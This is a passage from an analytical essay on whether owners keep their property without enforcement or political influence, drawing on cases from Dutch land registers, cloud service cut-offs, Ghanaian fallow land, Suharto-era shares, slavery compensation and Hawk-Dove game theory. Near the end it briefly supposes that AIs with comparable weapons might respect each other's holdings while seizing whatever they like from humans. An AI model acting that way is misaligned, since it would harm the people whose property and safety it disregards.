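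A key thus protects its holder very well against anyone who follows the existing rules, but not against a majority that adopts new ones. In 2016 the majority changed the rules to reverse a theft, but the same method would work against an honest holder. No court or police force was involved, so a cryptocurrency balance could survive the end of government as long as people kept the network running. Most of its value would still depend on outside enforcement in the broader sense, because that value would last only while enough other people continued to honour the entry.

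### Land

Land would still exist if nobody enforced ownership. A family living on a field could go on growing food after the courts closed, as long as they could keep other people off it and their neighbours didn't move the boundary. If someone settled on the far corner while they were away, they would have to remove him themselves.

Selling or mortgaging the land requires more cooperation than farming it. A buyer wants to know that the seller owns the land and that nobody else has a better claim. The buyer can check both in the land register, provided officials keep it accurate and courts follow it. The paper *Property and Sovereignty, Information and Audience* distinguishes the groups an owner has to deal with. Supporters of strong property rights tend to want substantial state help when owners deal with strangers or buyers, but are more likely to want the state kept in check when owners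 deal with neighbours or people who share the property.

The fraction of a holding's value that its owner would keep also depends on its size and location. A family living on a small farm might keep most of what the farm gives them. A company with a thousand rented houses in another country could occupy very few of them and would have no way to make the tenants in the rest pay. The houses would be as useful as before, but most of the benefit would go to whoever was living in them.

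An owner cannot hide land or move it out of a hostile government's reach. She can sometimes hide who owns it, but a register is meant to prevent that. Katz, in *Governing through owners*, argues that formalising property rights often makes owners more vulnerable to the state, although the usual argument for formal titles is that they make people more independent. Katz's reasoning is that a state which defines a right can also attach duties to it, and that a register gives the state someone to hold responsible for every plot.

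In her mild example, New York City makes commercial owners maintain the pavement outside their buildings, although it is public and they cannot charge anyone for using it. The city later made them liable for injuries from falls there and required them to insure against such claims. An official only needs to know who owns the building to find the responsible person.

Katz says that people who hold land informally depend less on the state, and the state has less power to burden them. However, their land is harder to sell or borrow against, so they give up part of its value to keep more control over the rest. She also points out that the state can depend on landowners. If it relies on them to maintain roads or keep order, it may have to give in to some of their demands, especially if the owners are few or act together.

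The German occupation of the Netherlands was a far worse case. The Dutch land register, introduced in 1832, records each plot's owner and any mortgages, and is the basis for property tax, according to Hoitink's *Dutch term*. During the Second World War the occupier traded more than 7,100 Jewish-owned properties, according to NL Times. Most went to entrepreneurs and property dealers, but several municipalities also bought some. The historian Raymund Schütz told Israel National News that these transactions had to go into the public land register.

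The register already linked each building to a named owner. It did not show which owners were Jewish, so the occupier must have had other information as well. Anyone who stole a house needed only a new entry to sell it, and the registration system then gave the buyer a recognised title. Researchers in Dutch municipalities are still working out who bought these properties and how local officials treated the owners who came back.

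### Compute

Compute combines the weaknesses of money and land. A data centre is a large building that cannot be moved, and it stops working without steady supplies from other people.

| What the user needs | Who has to cooperate | What happens if they stop |
|---|---|---|
| Chips in her own building | Her staff, and everyone who might take the chips | She loses the machines |
| Electricity and cooling | The electricity company, the water company, fuel suppliers | The machines stop, at once or when reserves run out |
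| Spare parts and repairs | Manufacturers and technicians | The machines keep running, but fewer of them each year |
| Software | The companies that license and update it | Some programs stop, and others go on working with unrepaired faults |
| New chips from abroad | The manufacturer, and the governments that grant export licences | Existing machines keep running, but she can't replace or add to them |
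| Rented cloud capacity | The cloud company and all of its suppliers | She loses access at once, perhaps along with her data |

Someone who owns her machines can reduce several of these dependencies. She can build a power station next to the data centre and keep spare parts, though the power station needs fuel and the spare chips become outdated. She may be able to disable stolen machines remotely, which stops the thief from using them but doesn't let her use them again. Someone who rents capacity has usually done none of this, because the appeal of renting is leaving it to the cloud company.

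Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner, lost access to Microsoft services that it said it had already paid for. The Russian oil company Rosneft owns 49.13% of Nayara, and the EU sanctioned Nayara's refinery on 18 July 2025. Microsoft then suspended its services to Nayara, which complained in a statement that Microsoft was restricting access to Nayara's own data and tools "despite these being acquired under fully paid-up licences" (quoted in The Week, *Microsoft suspends services to Nayara co sues firm in Delhi High Court*, 2025).

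According to Bar and Bench, the suspension affected email and cloud access, and Microsoft reportedly acted to comply with the EU sanctions. Nayara argued that neither Indian law nor its contract allowed the suspension. Outlook Business' *Microsoft Suspends Services to Russia-Backed Nayara, Firm Turns to India's Rediff* reported that Nayara asked the Delhi High Court to intervene and meanwhile arranged for the Indian company Rediff to provide communications. Microsoft restored the services before the hearing. It confirmed this in a statement quoted in Outlook Business' *Microsoft restores services to Nayara ahead of HC hearing*, and said it was still talking with the EU about keeping the service going.

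Nayara says it had fully paid, and Microsoft's statement confirms that there was a service to restore. Nayara mostly lost access to ordinary office software and data storage, and it lost no AI chips, but rented AI capacity could be cut off through the same chain of events. A decision in Brussels led an American company to cut off a customer in India, and the customer turned to a court in Delhi. Nayara's contract gave it grounds to go to court but did not keep its email running in the meantime.

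A cloud company may also cut off a customer under its own rules. In September 2025, Microsoft disabled some of the cloud storage and AI services used by a unit of Israel's defence ministry. Smith, in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, told employees that Microsoft had found evidence supporting parts of a *Guardian* report about the mass surveillance of civilians in Gaza and the West Bank. Microsoft's terms of service prohibit such surveillance. He wrote that the company had examined its own business records and had not looked at the customer's data. Israel is one of the best-armed states in the region, but it could not use its weapons to keep an account open at a data centre in the Netherlands.

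The unit appears to have moved the surveillance data out of the country within days of the *Guardian*'s report, before Microsoft announced its decision. Intelligence sources said it planned to use Amazon's cloud instead, according to the *Guardian* text reproduced in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Microsoft terminates IDF's access to technology used to operate mass surveillance system*. A customer loses time and money if it has to change suppliers, but it loses the service altogether only if every supplier refuses.

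Customers can also lose a service because of a rule aimed at other people. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered the AI company Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) explains that the company had to disable both models for all its customers to comply. CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (2026) notes that the directive did not require a general shutdown. American customers lost access too, although the order did not cover them. Anthropic's other models were unaffected. The company disagreed with the order and said it was working to restore access.

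In these cases, institutions were working normally, and companies withdrew service to follow government orders or apply their own terms. If all enforcement stopped, a cloud company might keep serving anyone who could offer it something useful, such as fuel or protection. A customer's prepaid subscription would then matter less than what she could offer that month.

### Calculating a share with the retained fraction

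Two parties can own equally valuable things and still be very unequal without enforcement. In an invented example, A and B each have a balance sheet of 50:

- A has 40 in bank deposits and prepaid cloud services, which would be worth nothing to it without enforcement. It also has a farm worth 10, from which it could still get half the value. It keeps 5, so its retained fraction is 5/50, or 10%.
- B has 20 in bank deposits, which would also be worth nothing to it. It has another 30 in machines, fuel and food at a site that it can defend by itself, and it would keep all of that. Its retained fraction is 30/50, or 60%.

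Together they would keep 35. A would have 5 of the 35, or about 14%, and B would have 30, or about 86%. In general, if V is the value of a party's holdings under present enforcement and r is its retained fraction, then

A's share without enforcement = (r_A × V_A) / (r_A × V_A + r_B × V_B).

As in the 99-to-1 example, a loss that took the same fraction from both sides would leave their shares unchanged. The shares change here because the fraction B keeps is six times the fraction A keeps.

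The formula assumes that enforcement stops for everyone, but it can stop for one owner alone, as when Russia's central bank lost the use of its reserves while other owners kept theirs. If the same thing happened to A, it would have 5 and B would still have 50. A would hold about 9% of the total, and B's share would rise even though its holdings hadn't changed.

The calculation also treats whatever A loses as gone, which is roughly right for a bank balance but wrong for the farm. If A can no longer use half of the farm, someone else probably can, and if that is B, the result is even more unequal. The units are also a problem, because people pay less for things they expect to lose, and without enforcement there might be no common price for A's grain and B's fuel. The figure of 35 is therefore best read as a rough measure of what the two could do with what they had left.

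The fraction of its worth that an asset keeps without enforcement also changes over time. B's machines might do as much as before in the first week, but after five years without new parts, many of them would have failed. The farm could by then be worth more than at the start, if A still held it.

### Skills, knowledge and weapons

A surgeon's skill is safer than her savings because nobody can transfer it to another account. If a government takes away her licence, she still knows how to remove an appendix. But she needs instruments and an anaesthetist to operate, and most of her income comes from paying patients. An armed group could also force her to work for it. She would keep her skill, but the group would control how she used it and would get the benefit.

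Knowledge is different because many people can use it at once. If a rival copies a baker's recipe, the baker can still make the bread, but she loses the advantage of being the only one who can. Patents and copyright protect that kind of advantage, and without courts it would mostly disappear unless she could keep the recipe secret. The fraction of its value that knowledge would retain therefore depends on whether that value comes from using it or from excluding others. A method of purifying water would still save its holder's life, but the exclusive right to license a popular song would be worth nothing.

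Weapons work even on people who do not accept that the holder has a right to them, or to anything else. They can also raise the retained fraction of other holdings, as the rifle does for the farmer's grain. But a rifle needs ammunition, and its owner cannot use it while asleep. Larger weapons depend on more people. A general whose tank crews stop obeying him has lost control of the tanks, even if they are still in his yard and registered in his name. His command depends on the crews recognising his rank, much as a deposit depends on a bank recognising a balance.

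The word "only" in premise 1 is nearly right for a bank deposit or a rented cloud account, but wrong for food in the farmer's barn or a skill in the surgeon's hands. Most assets are somewhere in between, and owners can partly choose how much their assets depend on enforcement. Gold becomes more dependent on other people when its owner puts it in a vault, and compute becomes less so when its owner buys the machines and a generator. Greater independence usually means lower income, because the uses that need the most cooperation, such as lending, renting out and trading at a distance, are also among the most profitable.

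## Do owners lose property when they lose political influence?

Owners accept depending on enforcement because it usually benefits them, and in most years the courts and police protect them. According to premise 4 of the objection, over longer periods owners' claims stay recognized only while the owners have influence over the institutions that recognize them. We can test this by comparing what happened to the property of owners with more and less influence, or by tracking what happened to owners' property after they lost influence.

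### Which losses count

The AI researcher Beren Millidge has used the decline of the European aristocracy to argue that humans who owned all the capital at the start of an AI boom would not keep their share of the economy. Before the Industrial Revolution, he points out, landowners held most of the capital and controlled politics. Factories, railways and canals needed huge investments, so the landowners should have been well placed to own the new economy. But within 100 to 200 years they had become a minor force in it, even in countries where the change was peaceful.

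His explanation is mostly about growth. The new fortunes came from new industries that landowners didn't understand, and someone who had invested in every established business would still have missed the new ones. He adds that even small losses would eventually eliminate nearly all of the original owners' share. If they lose 1% of their share to newcomers in each round of growth and never win any back, they have half of it left after 69 rounds.

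An owner's share of total wealth can fall without a court rejecting her title. Suppose a landowner has an estate worth £100,000 and everyone else together has another £100,000. If the others' wealth grows to £900,000 while hers stays the same, her share falls from 50% to 10%, though she still owns every acre. If nobody's wealth grows but the government gives four fifths of her estate to other people, her share also falls to 10%.

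Only the government's taking of property is relevant to the objection about property. Christiano's argument already addresses slow growth, since he advises copying whatever makes the newcomers grow. A commenter on Millidge's essay similarly replied that if people could build competitive AI that was truly loyal to them, it would be like an industrial revolution in which aristocrats with a given percentage of the capital also had that percentage of the industrialists and workers working to enrich them. Another commenter asked why anyone should worry about outcomes under capitalism when a very powerful AI could abolish it, or rebuild it without human property rights. Millidge had excluded that danger by assuming peace.

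One of his reasons, that investors have little control over managers who know much more about the business, is only partly a problem of enforcement. A shareholder can have undisputed title to a tenth of a company while its managers spend the profits on themselves. If she finds out and no court will stop them, enforcement has failed, but even a good court can't help her if she never finds out.

### Fallow land in Ghana

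A good test of premise 4 would compare people who live under the same institutions and differ mainly in their influence. *The Profits of Power* (Goldstein and Udry, 2008) comes close to this comparison in its study of farmers in Akwapim, in southern Ghana. Most of the farmland there ultimately belongs to a paramount chieftaincy. Matrilineages, which are extended families traced through the mother, allot plots to their members according to need and political influence.

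Any farmer's growing crops are safe. But the main way to keep the soil fertile is to leave a plot fallow, and a farmer may lose the plot to someone else during those years. Soil scientists working in the area consider six to eight years of fallow sufficient, while the median fallow in the sample was four years.

The model that Goldstein and Udry use treats the danger of losing a plot as an extra reason to be impatient. If ω is the annual chance of losing a fallow plot and δ is the farmer's discount rate, each year of waiting multiplies the present value of a later harvest by

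(1 − ω) / (1 + δ).

At a discount rate of 10%, a harvest a year away is worth 91% of the same harvest now if the farmer is certain to keep the plot. It is worth 73% if there is a 20% chance of losing the plot first, and 55% if the chance is 40%. We would therefore expect farmers with insecure plots to cut their fallows short.

Goldstein and Udry chose 60 married couples in each of four village clusters, and interviewers saw each husband and wife 15 times over two years. About 18% of the people in the sample held a local office, such as head of a lineage or spokesman for a chief. These office holders left their plots fallow for almost two years longer than other members of their own households did on similar land.

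To check whether office holders are just better or more patient farmers, Goldstein and Udry compared plots belonging to the same person. They could do this because most people in the area farm several plots that they obtained in different ways. Office holders left land from their own matrilineage fallow for over two years longer than their other plots. Patience doesn't easily explain this difference, because a patient farmer should be patient on all her land. A lineage head's standing could explain it, since it helps him mainly with land that the lineage controls.

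Goldstein and Udry used how long people had held their plots to estimate the annual risk of losing one while it lay fallow. The risk was about 20% for a man who held office and farmed his own lineage's land, and over 40% for a woman who held no office and farmed land from outside her lineage. If those rates stayed constant, the man would have a 26% chance of still holding a plot after six years of fallow, and the woman would have less than 5%.

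Unlike office-holders, wealthier farmers did not leave their land fallow for longer. Farmers with an extra million cedis (the average person had 700,000) fallowed for about a month less, a difference too small to distinguish from zero. Goldstein and Udry also considered whether villages might give offices to people because they farmed well. People who had inherited their offices also fallowed for longer, which makes that explanation less likely.

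The study covers one district and only 45 office holders, about five of them women. Its estimates of risk come from a statistical model, not a record of who took which plot. The farmers also held a right to use land that their lineage could reassign, so their claims were weaker than those of owners with registered titles. Goldstein and Udry think the system survives partly because it gives land to people who need it, and they note that West Africa has almost no landless rural class.

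Still, this is strong evidence for premise 4 in places where officials have discretion over who holds what. On the other side, people without any office in the same villages, under the same chiefs, almost never lost a plot while they were cultivating it. The local custom on crops was clear and left little to negotiate.

### Share prices and a president's health

In *Estimating the Value of Political Connections* (2001), Fisman studied what investors expected to happen to well-connected Indonesian companies if President Suharto, who had ruled since the 1960s, left office. He followed the share prices of 79 firms from the country's largest business groups as six rumours about Suharto's health reached the Jakarta stock exchange between 1995 and 1997. Consultants in Jakarta had rated each group from 1 to 5 by how much its profits depended on political connections, and the groups run by Suharto's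 children received a 5.

In all six episodes, the more dependent firms did worse. The gap was wider when the rumour was more serious. Fisman measured seriousness by how far the whole market fell, after allowing for movements elsewhere in Asia. For each 1% fall in the market, a firm lost about 0.28 percentage points more than a firm one step below it on the scale.

Investment bankers told Fisman that the market would probably drop by 20% if Suharto died suddenly. On his estimates, a firm would then lose about 5.8 more points for each step on the scale, so the most dependent firms would lose about 23 points more than the least dependent. Fisman warns that this calculation goes far beyond the data. As a check, he looked at the week after Indonesia floated its currency in August 1997, when investors were worried about things other than Suharto's health. Connected firms did no worse than others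 that week.

Reverse causation is hardly a problem here, because a company's profits can't make a president ill. It is less clear what the share prices measure, since they include the value of contracts, licences and protection from competitors that investors expected a firm to receive. A firm could lose all of these and keep every factory it owned. In Barzel's terms, its economic rights would have shrunk, but many of those rights were favours, and premise 4 is about claims that institutions would recognise for anyone.

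When Suharto resigned in May 1998, Fisman found no systematic relation between share prices and connections. His possible explanations are that the currency had collapsed, there were riots, few shares were changing hands, investors had long expected the resignation, and the new president was Suharto's longtime associate. Later data fit his original result better. *Does Democratization Promote Competition?*, a World Bank working paper, reports that firms with connections to Suharto lost substantial market share after he resigned. However, losing customers to a competitor is very different from having property expropriated.

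### Protection from the state and protection from other people

Owners need protection from other citizens, such as debtors who don't pay, and from their rulers. In *Unbundling Institutions*, Acemoglu and Johnson (2005) studied which protection matters more for a country's prosperity. They call the rules that govern deals between ordinary citizens "contracting institutions" and the rules that protect citizens from governments and elites "property rights institutions". Their main measure of property rights institutions was a seven-point rating of how tightly a country constrains its executive.

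Rich countries tend to do better on both measures, but that may be because they can afford better courts. Acemoglu and Johnson therefore looked for historical facts that shaped institutions and, they argue, affect incomes today only through those institutions. They studied only former European colonies. Where European settlers had died in large numbers, colonisers tended to set up regimes for extracting wealth, which left weak limits on rulers. Colonisation by Britain rather than another power had little effect on those limits, but it left legal procedures that require far fewer formal steps to collect a debt.

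When limits on rulers and contract enforcement were analyzed together, limits on rulers had a very large effect on income. In the main estimate, for 51 countries, improving these limits by one standard deviation raises income per person more than sixfold, while the simple correlation implies less than a doubling. In earlier work, Acemoglu attributed a similar gap to the difficulty of measuring institutions, which makes simple correlations too small. Weak contract enforcement had no detectable harmful effect on income, investment or bank credit, but it was associated with smaller stock markets.

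Their explanation is that people can work around bad courts. Lenders can charge more interest, or lend only to people with a reputation to protect. These remedies don't work against a ruler, because no contract can bind the party who decides which contracts to enforce.

The figures on settler deaths are disputed. Albouy (2012), in *The Colonial Origins of Comparative Development*, showed that an earlier study had assigned 36 of its 64 countries mortality rates from other countries, and argued that the link with expropriation risk is not robust once the data are corrected. Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson (2012), in *Hither Thou Shalt Come, But No Further*, replied that he wanted to discard almost 60% of their sample without good reason. The 2005 paper reuses the mortality figures but gets similar results using population density in 1500 instead. Braunfels (2016), in *Further Unbundling Institutions*,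 separated political accountability from the protection of property, again in former colonies. He found that accountability had a strong effect on income, but found only some evidence that property protection had an effect.

This research makes it plausible that owners have more to fear from the state than from each other, but it doesn't show that each owner needs influence over the state. A firm limit on the executive protects people the ruler dislikes as well as his friends, and most owners in a country with the top rating for such limits have no personal influence over anyone in government. Also, the outcome Acemoglu and Johnson explain is national income, which could rise or fall whether or not a particular group keeps its holdings.

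### Slave owners in Britain and the United States

Two governments ended slavery within about 30 years of each other and treated the owners very differently. The "property" was people, whom nobody could rightfully own. If anyone deserved compensation, it was the people they had enslaved. This comparison concerns only enforcement, meaning what happened to the owners once the state stopped recognising their legal claims.

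British slave owners had a powerful lobby, the West India Interest, with strongholds in Bristol, Liverpool and Glasgow (SOAS, 2023). It also had members in both houses of Parliament, and abolitionists could not get a law passed without negotiating with the owners. *The collection of slavery compensation, 1835-43* (Anson and Bennett, 2022) reports that the Act of August 1833 emancipated more than 800,000 people, and that the compromise that secured it included £20 million for the owners. That was about 40% of the government's annual spending.

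The freed people received no money. The Act made them apprentices, and most had to keep working without pay for several years, as Full Fact's *This is what we know about the government loan* explains. So the owners received both compensation and more forced labour. Some owners still complained about the compensation process, in letters that The National Archives have put online.

Slave owners lost the legal right to hold people, but their influence got them a good price for giving it up. The money also went to many owners with no influence of their own. According to a submission to the REF, the official assessment of research at British universities, awards went to 46,000 slave owners. Few of them can have known a minister, and many were women, who could not vote. They benefited from terms that better-connected owners had negotiated. An owner without influence may therefore be safe as long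 as institutions treat her the same way as someone they don't want to offend.

Before 1861, American slave owners had at least as much political power as British slave owners. Presidents, Supreme Court justices and many leading members of Congress owned slaves. The southern states then seceded, their representatives left Congress, and they lost the Civil War. The Thirteenth Amendment abolished slavery in 1865. Three years later the Fourteenth Amendment prohibited the federal government and the states from compensating anyone for the emancipation of a slave, and declared all such claims "illegal and void".

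Political influence may not fully explain why British owners received £20 million and American owners were denied compensation, because the countries differed in other ways. The market value of the four million people enslaved in the United States was roughly $3 billion, about 50 times what the federal government spent in a year before the war, so full compensation might have been impossible whoever controlled Congress. The Fourteenth Amendment's ban on compensation also applied to owners in Kentucky and other slave states that had stayed in the Union. In 1862, when those states' representatives still had some bargaining power, Lincoln had offered the states federal money for gradual emancipation, and they had refused.

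The federal government was willing to pay slave owners when the sums were small and the owners were loyal. When Congress ended slavery in the District of Columbia in April 1862, it offered loyal owners up to $300 for each person freed.

The defeated planters also kept most of their land. The Union army had settled thousands of freed families on plantations along the south-eastern coast, but in 1865 President Andrew Johnson pardoned most former Confederates and ordered the return of much of this land. This could be evidence that land titles survive even military defeat, but it could equally be explained by the planters having gained the president's support.

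### India's princes and Uganda's Asians

When India became independent in 1947, more than 500 princes ruled states of their own. They handed over their territories, and in return the government promised them annual tax-free payments, known as privy purses, which the constitution of 1950 guaranteed. By then the princes had given up the land and soldiers they might have used to enforce the bargain.

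In 1970 Indira Gandhi's government tried to abolish the payments by amending the constitution. The bill passed the lower house but narrowly missed the two-thirds majority it needed in the upper house. The president then withdrew recognition from the princes. They went to the Supreme Court, which ruled in December that he had no power to do this. Gandhi called an election, won a large majority, and had the constitution amended before the end of 1971.

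The court protected the princes for about a year, until their opponents had enough votes to change the rules that the court was applying. As with the stolen ether in 2016, the people who controlled the rules could change them instead of breaking them. The princes had some political influence, since several sat in Parliament and others campaigned against Gandhi, but they had too few votes. They lost the asset that depended most directly on the government's willingness to pay, though many kept palaces and other private wealth.

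Uganda's Asians had much more wealth than influence. Many of their families had arrived under British rule. By 1972 they made up about 1% of the population but owned a large part of the country's trade and industry. That August the military ruler, Idi Amin, gave most of them 90 days to leave. They could take almost no money with them. His government handed many of their shops, factories and houses to soldiers and supporters.

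Nobody's property was really safe under Amin, but the expulsion singled out one group of owners, as institutions can according to premise 3. It also shows that wealth doesn't automatically turn into influence over the people with guns. The Asians' money had paid for schools and businesses and provided much of the tax revenue, but Amin expelled them anyway.

The later history fits premise 4 less well. In the 1980s and 1990s, Ugandan governments passed and carried out laws that let the former owners reclaim their property, and many did. The owners had gained hardly any votes in the meantime, but the government had reason to honour their claims because it wanted investment and foreign aid.

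### Owners who stayed rich

One commenter on Millidge's essay objected that the heirs of European nobles are still very rich on average, so the aristocracy is an example of successful ownership. The Duke of Westminster's family, for example, still owns a large part of Mayfair and Belgravia in London, which it acquired through a marriage in 1677. It has kept this land even though the House of Lords lost its power to block most legislation in 1911 and most hereditary peers lost their seats there in 1999.

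In 1967 Parliament let many tenants with long leases, including some of the estate's, buy their houses outright, at prices that the duke's trustees considered far too low. The trustees took the case to the European Court of Human Rights and lost in 1986. The family still received payment for the houses and kept most of the rest of the estate. A duke with billions of pounds also has influence without a seat in Parliament, because ministers will take his calls and he can hire good lawyers.

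Germany's ruling princes lost their thrones in 1918. In 1926 about 14.5 million people voted in a referendum to take the princes' property without compensation. Fewer than a million voted against, because most opponents stayed home. The proposal still failed because it needed the support of half of all eligible voters. The princes still had allies, including President Hindenburg, but the threshold also protected them, though nobody had written it for their benefit.

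After 1945, the authorities in the Soviet zone of Germany confiscated all estates larger than 100 hectares without compensation. In the western zones, landowners mostly kept theirs. Neither group had much influence over the occupying armies, and some families had land on both sides. The occupiers differed in their view of private property, so a landowner in Bavaria kept his estate largely because of the kind of government he lived under.

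Foreign investors are another group that can hold on to property without votes. Many countries have signed treaties that let an investor bring a claim against the state before international arbitrators. Argentina took control of the oil company YPF from the Spanish firm Repsol in 2012. Repsol began arbitration, and in 2014 Argentina agreed to give it $5 billion in bonds. That same year, a tribunal in The Hague awarded more than $50 billion to the former majority owners of the Russian oil company Yukos, but a decade later Russia had not paid.

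Repsol had no say in who governed Argentina, but the Spanish government backed it, and Argentina wanted to borrow abroad again. Counting this as borrowed influence would preserve premise 4 but make it close to unfalsifiable, because almost any owner who stays secure will turn out to have an influential friend, or to share an interest with someone who has one. The premise is definite only if it refers to influence that owners can themselves use and lose.

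### How far the cases can be trusted

Confiscations get more attention than cases in which owners kept their property. Histories of Uganda describe the expulsion of 1972, but hardly anyone writes about a small, unpopular minority that collected its rents for 80 years without incident. Suppose 200 groups of owners lost their political influence over some period and governments expropriated 20 of them. Someone who had read about only those 20 would think premise 4 almost always held, when only one group in ten had lost its property.

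Examples of owners who kept their property can also mislead. In the thread under Millidge's essay, another commenter replied to the point about rich nobles by asking about the French royal family, the Qing dynasty and Native American chiefs, and added that people notice the royals who survived. A fair test would start with a list of groups that lost influence, chosen without regard to what later happened to their property. None of the cases above were chosen that way. The studies from Ghana and Indonesia avoid the problem because they include owners with and without influence from the start.

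It is also hard to tell what caused what. Wealth buys influence, as it did for the West India Interest, so owners who are losing their wealth will often lose their influence too. A war or revolution can also remove both at once. The southern planters lost their seats in Congress and their claims to own people through the same rebellion, so their case doesn't show what Congress would have done to owners who had lost only their seats. The Indian princes are a better test in this respect, because there was no war and more than 20 years passed between the surrender of their states and the end of their payments.

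This evidence supports a weaker version of premise 4. Influence makes property more secure, and it matters most when officials have discretion or when a majority can rewrite the rules for one group. The evidence doesn't show that owners without influence always lose their property eventually.

Over the periods Christiano has in mind, though, even a small annual risk would add up. If owners without influence faced a 0.5% chance of expropriation each year, about 37% would still have their property after 200 years and fewer than 1% after 1,000. If the chance were 0.05%, about 61% would still have it after 1,000 years. We can't tell from a handful of famous cases which of these rates is closer to the truth.

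## Can property stay secure for owners who have no influence?

Most people keep their homes and savings for life with little personal influence over government. One explanation is that leaving other people's property alone benefits everyone, including those strong enough to take it. Property would then be a self-enforcing arrangement, which each party has reason to keep as long as the others do. Owners could be secure without influence over any institution, and premise 4 of the objection, that owners need influence to keep their claims recognized in the long run, would be false.

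### Hume's two rowers

In *Of the origin of justice and property*, David Hume describes how property could arise in this way without a sovereign. He starts from the fact that possessions are easy to steal. Nobody can take away a person's peace of mind, and someone who injures her body gains no use of it. But her coat would keep a thief just as warm as it kept her, and there are never enough coats for everyone who wants one.

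Hume's remedy is a convention that leaves each person in possession of what she has. Each person sees that it is in her interest to leave other people's goods alone provided they do the same for her, and each can see that the others see it too. This convention isn't a promise, since two men rowing a boat cooperate in the same way without promising each other anything. Hume thought the rule developed slowly, as people repeatedly experienced the trouble that breaking it caused, and he compared it to the development of languages and of gold and silver as money.

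The convention doesn't require people to be kind. Hume thought goodwill towards strangers was far too weak to restrain the love of gain. He thought only the love of gain itself could do that, because people acquire much more by preserving society than by taking what they can and living with the violence that follows.

Course notes for Pomona College's *Philosophy 33* explain why the rowers need no one to force them. Each man most wants to cross the river, so the best outcome for both is that both row, and the worst for either is to row alone and get nowhere. Once both are rowing, neither gains by stopping. Other notes from Pomona College suggest how Hobbes might reply. A rower who stops doesn't get across, but a thief who takes a coat gets the coat. The cases would be alike only if the whole convention collapsed as soon as he took it.

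In a city of a million people, one more theft has no noticeable effect on whether property rights survive, so the general benefits of property don't give a thief a reason not to steal. To be deterred, he has to expect a bad consequence for himself, such as a fight with the owner.

### Owners who fight and intruders who give way

Biologists study when animals will fight over a resource using a simple game that John Maynard Smith and his colleagues developed in the 1970s. Two animals meet over a prize worth V. A Hawk always fights, and a Dove gives way to a Hawk. If two Doves meet, each has an even chance of getting the prize. If two Hawks meet, each has an even chance of winning V and an even chance of losing C to injury, so each expects (V − C)/2.

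An animal using a third strategy, called Bourgeois, fights when it is the owner and gives way when it is the intruder. Suppose each animal is equally often the owner and the intruder, winning the prize adds 2 to its payoff, and an injury subtracts 4. The table shows the average payoff to the strategy on the left.

| | Against Hawk | Against Dove | Against Bourgeois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawk | −1 | 2 | 0.5 |
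| Dove | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Bourgeois | −0.5 | 1.5 | 1 |

Two Bourgeois players never fight. The owner gets 2 and the intruder gets nothing, so each averages 1. A Hawk who joins a Bourgeois population wins 2 whenever it is the owner. When it is the intruder, the other animal fights back and the Hawk expects −1, so it averages 0.5. A Dove also averages 0.5, because it gives up things it owns. Both do worse than the Bourgeois players, so the convention of respecting ownership lasts without police or any influence over anyone.

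If the prize is instead worth 4 and an injury subtracts 2, a fight is worth 1 on average. A Hawk among Bourgeois players gets 4 as the owner and 1 as the intruder, an average of 2.5, while Bourgeois players average only 2 against each other, so Hawks spread and the convention fails. In general, if the prize is worth V and an injury subtracts C, a Hawk earns (3V − C)/4 against Bourgeois, and Bourgeois earns V/2 against itself. The convention therefore lasts only if an intruder would lose more from an injury than the prize is worth (C > V).

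Both animals in this game fight equally well. If they don't, let p be the intruder's chance of winning and c the cost to it of losing. Attacking an owner who will resist is worthwhile if

p × V > (1 − p) × c.

Suppose an intruder gains 2 if it wins a fight over property and loses 4 if it is defeated. With an even chance of winning, it expects −1 and stays away. With a 90% chance, it expects 1.8 − 0.4 = 1.4 and attacks, as it would at any chance above two thirds. An intruder with less to lose may also attack at lower odds. If it risks only a machine worth 1, it expects 0.5 from an even fight. The owner may leave without resisting, because with a 10% chance of winning and an injury that would lose her 4, she expects −3.4 from fighting, while leaving loses her only the property. Owners might therefore keep moving out without any visible violence.

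Property could meanwhile survive among the strong. Two AIs with similar weapons might each lose a lot by fighting, and so respect each other's holdings while taking whatever they liked from humans. Owners may also lose under a self-enforcing arrangement. If everyone in the game followed the opposite rule, with owners giving way and intruders fighting, each would still average 1 and nobody would gain by changing. Any difference that both sides can see, including the one between a human and an AI, could settle who gives way.

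In his *Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), Hume imagined rational creatures living among people but too weak ever to resist or retaliate. He thought that people ought to treat such creatures gently but would owe them no justice, and that the creatures could not own property.

Even where owners reliably win, they may win because they are stronger. The biologist Nick Davies reported in 1978 that a male speckled wood butterfly in a patch of sunlight always drove off a newcomer, apparently because it had got there first. Later experiments suggested that residents won because the sun had warmed them up.

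### Neighbours without courts

People can also protect an owner who would lose a fight. For *Order without Law* (1991), the legal scholar Robert Ellickson interviewed ranchers and their neighbours in Shasta County, California, about cattle that strayed onto other people's land. In some parts of the county the law made the cattle's owner pay for the damage, and in others it generally didn't if the land was unfenced. Residents often misunderstood these rules, but this hardly mattered because almost everyone agreed that people should control their own animals, whatever the local law was.

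Neighbours kept a rough mental tally of favours and damage, and let small debts balance out over the years. If a rancher kept ignoring complaints, people gossiped about him. If that failed, someone might drive his cattle far away or threaten to injure them. Lawsuits were rare, and neighbours disapproved of them.

Ellickson concluded that close-knit groups tend to develop norms that make the group as a whole better off in everyday matters. In a close-knit group, as he defined it, information about people's behaviour spreads easily and power to reward and punish is widely distributed. A retired couple with one field had no official influence, but they could embarrass a rancher or withhold a favour from him, which gave them some hold over him because he needed his neighbours. A neighbour who needs nothing from the others and fears nothing they can do is outside the group.

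### Rulers who gain from secure owners

A ruler may protect the property of people he doesn't need to fear, because he can tax them. The economist Mancur Olson made this argument in *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (1993). A roving bandit takes everything he can carry, since whatever he leaves will go to the next bandit. A bandit who settles down and controls all the theft in one territory does better by taking only part of what people produce each year and keeping other bandits away from the rest. People who are confident they will keep the rest produce more for him to tax.

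The longer the ruler expects to stay in power, the more he gains by taxing property instead of seizing it. Suppose a farm pays him 10 a year in tax. He could instead seize its animals and tools and sell them for 60, but the farm would then produce nothing. If he expects to rule for ten years, taxing the farm brings in 100, so he leaves the animals and tools alone. If he expects a coup in three years, taxing it brings in only 30, so he seizes them.

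Olson's farmer is safe without a vote because the ruler needs her to keep farming. Someone who only collects rent is much less safe by the same reasoning. If AIs work her land and maintain the machines on it, a ruler who takes the title gets the same harvest and also collects the rent. He has reason to hesitate only if taking her land would frighten the AIs or other people whose work he needs.

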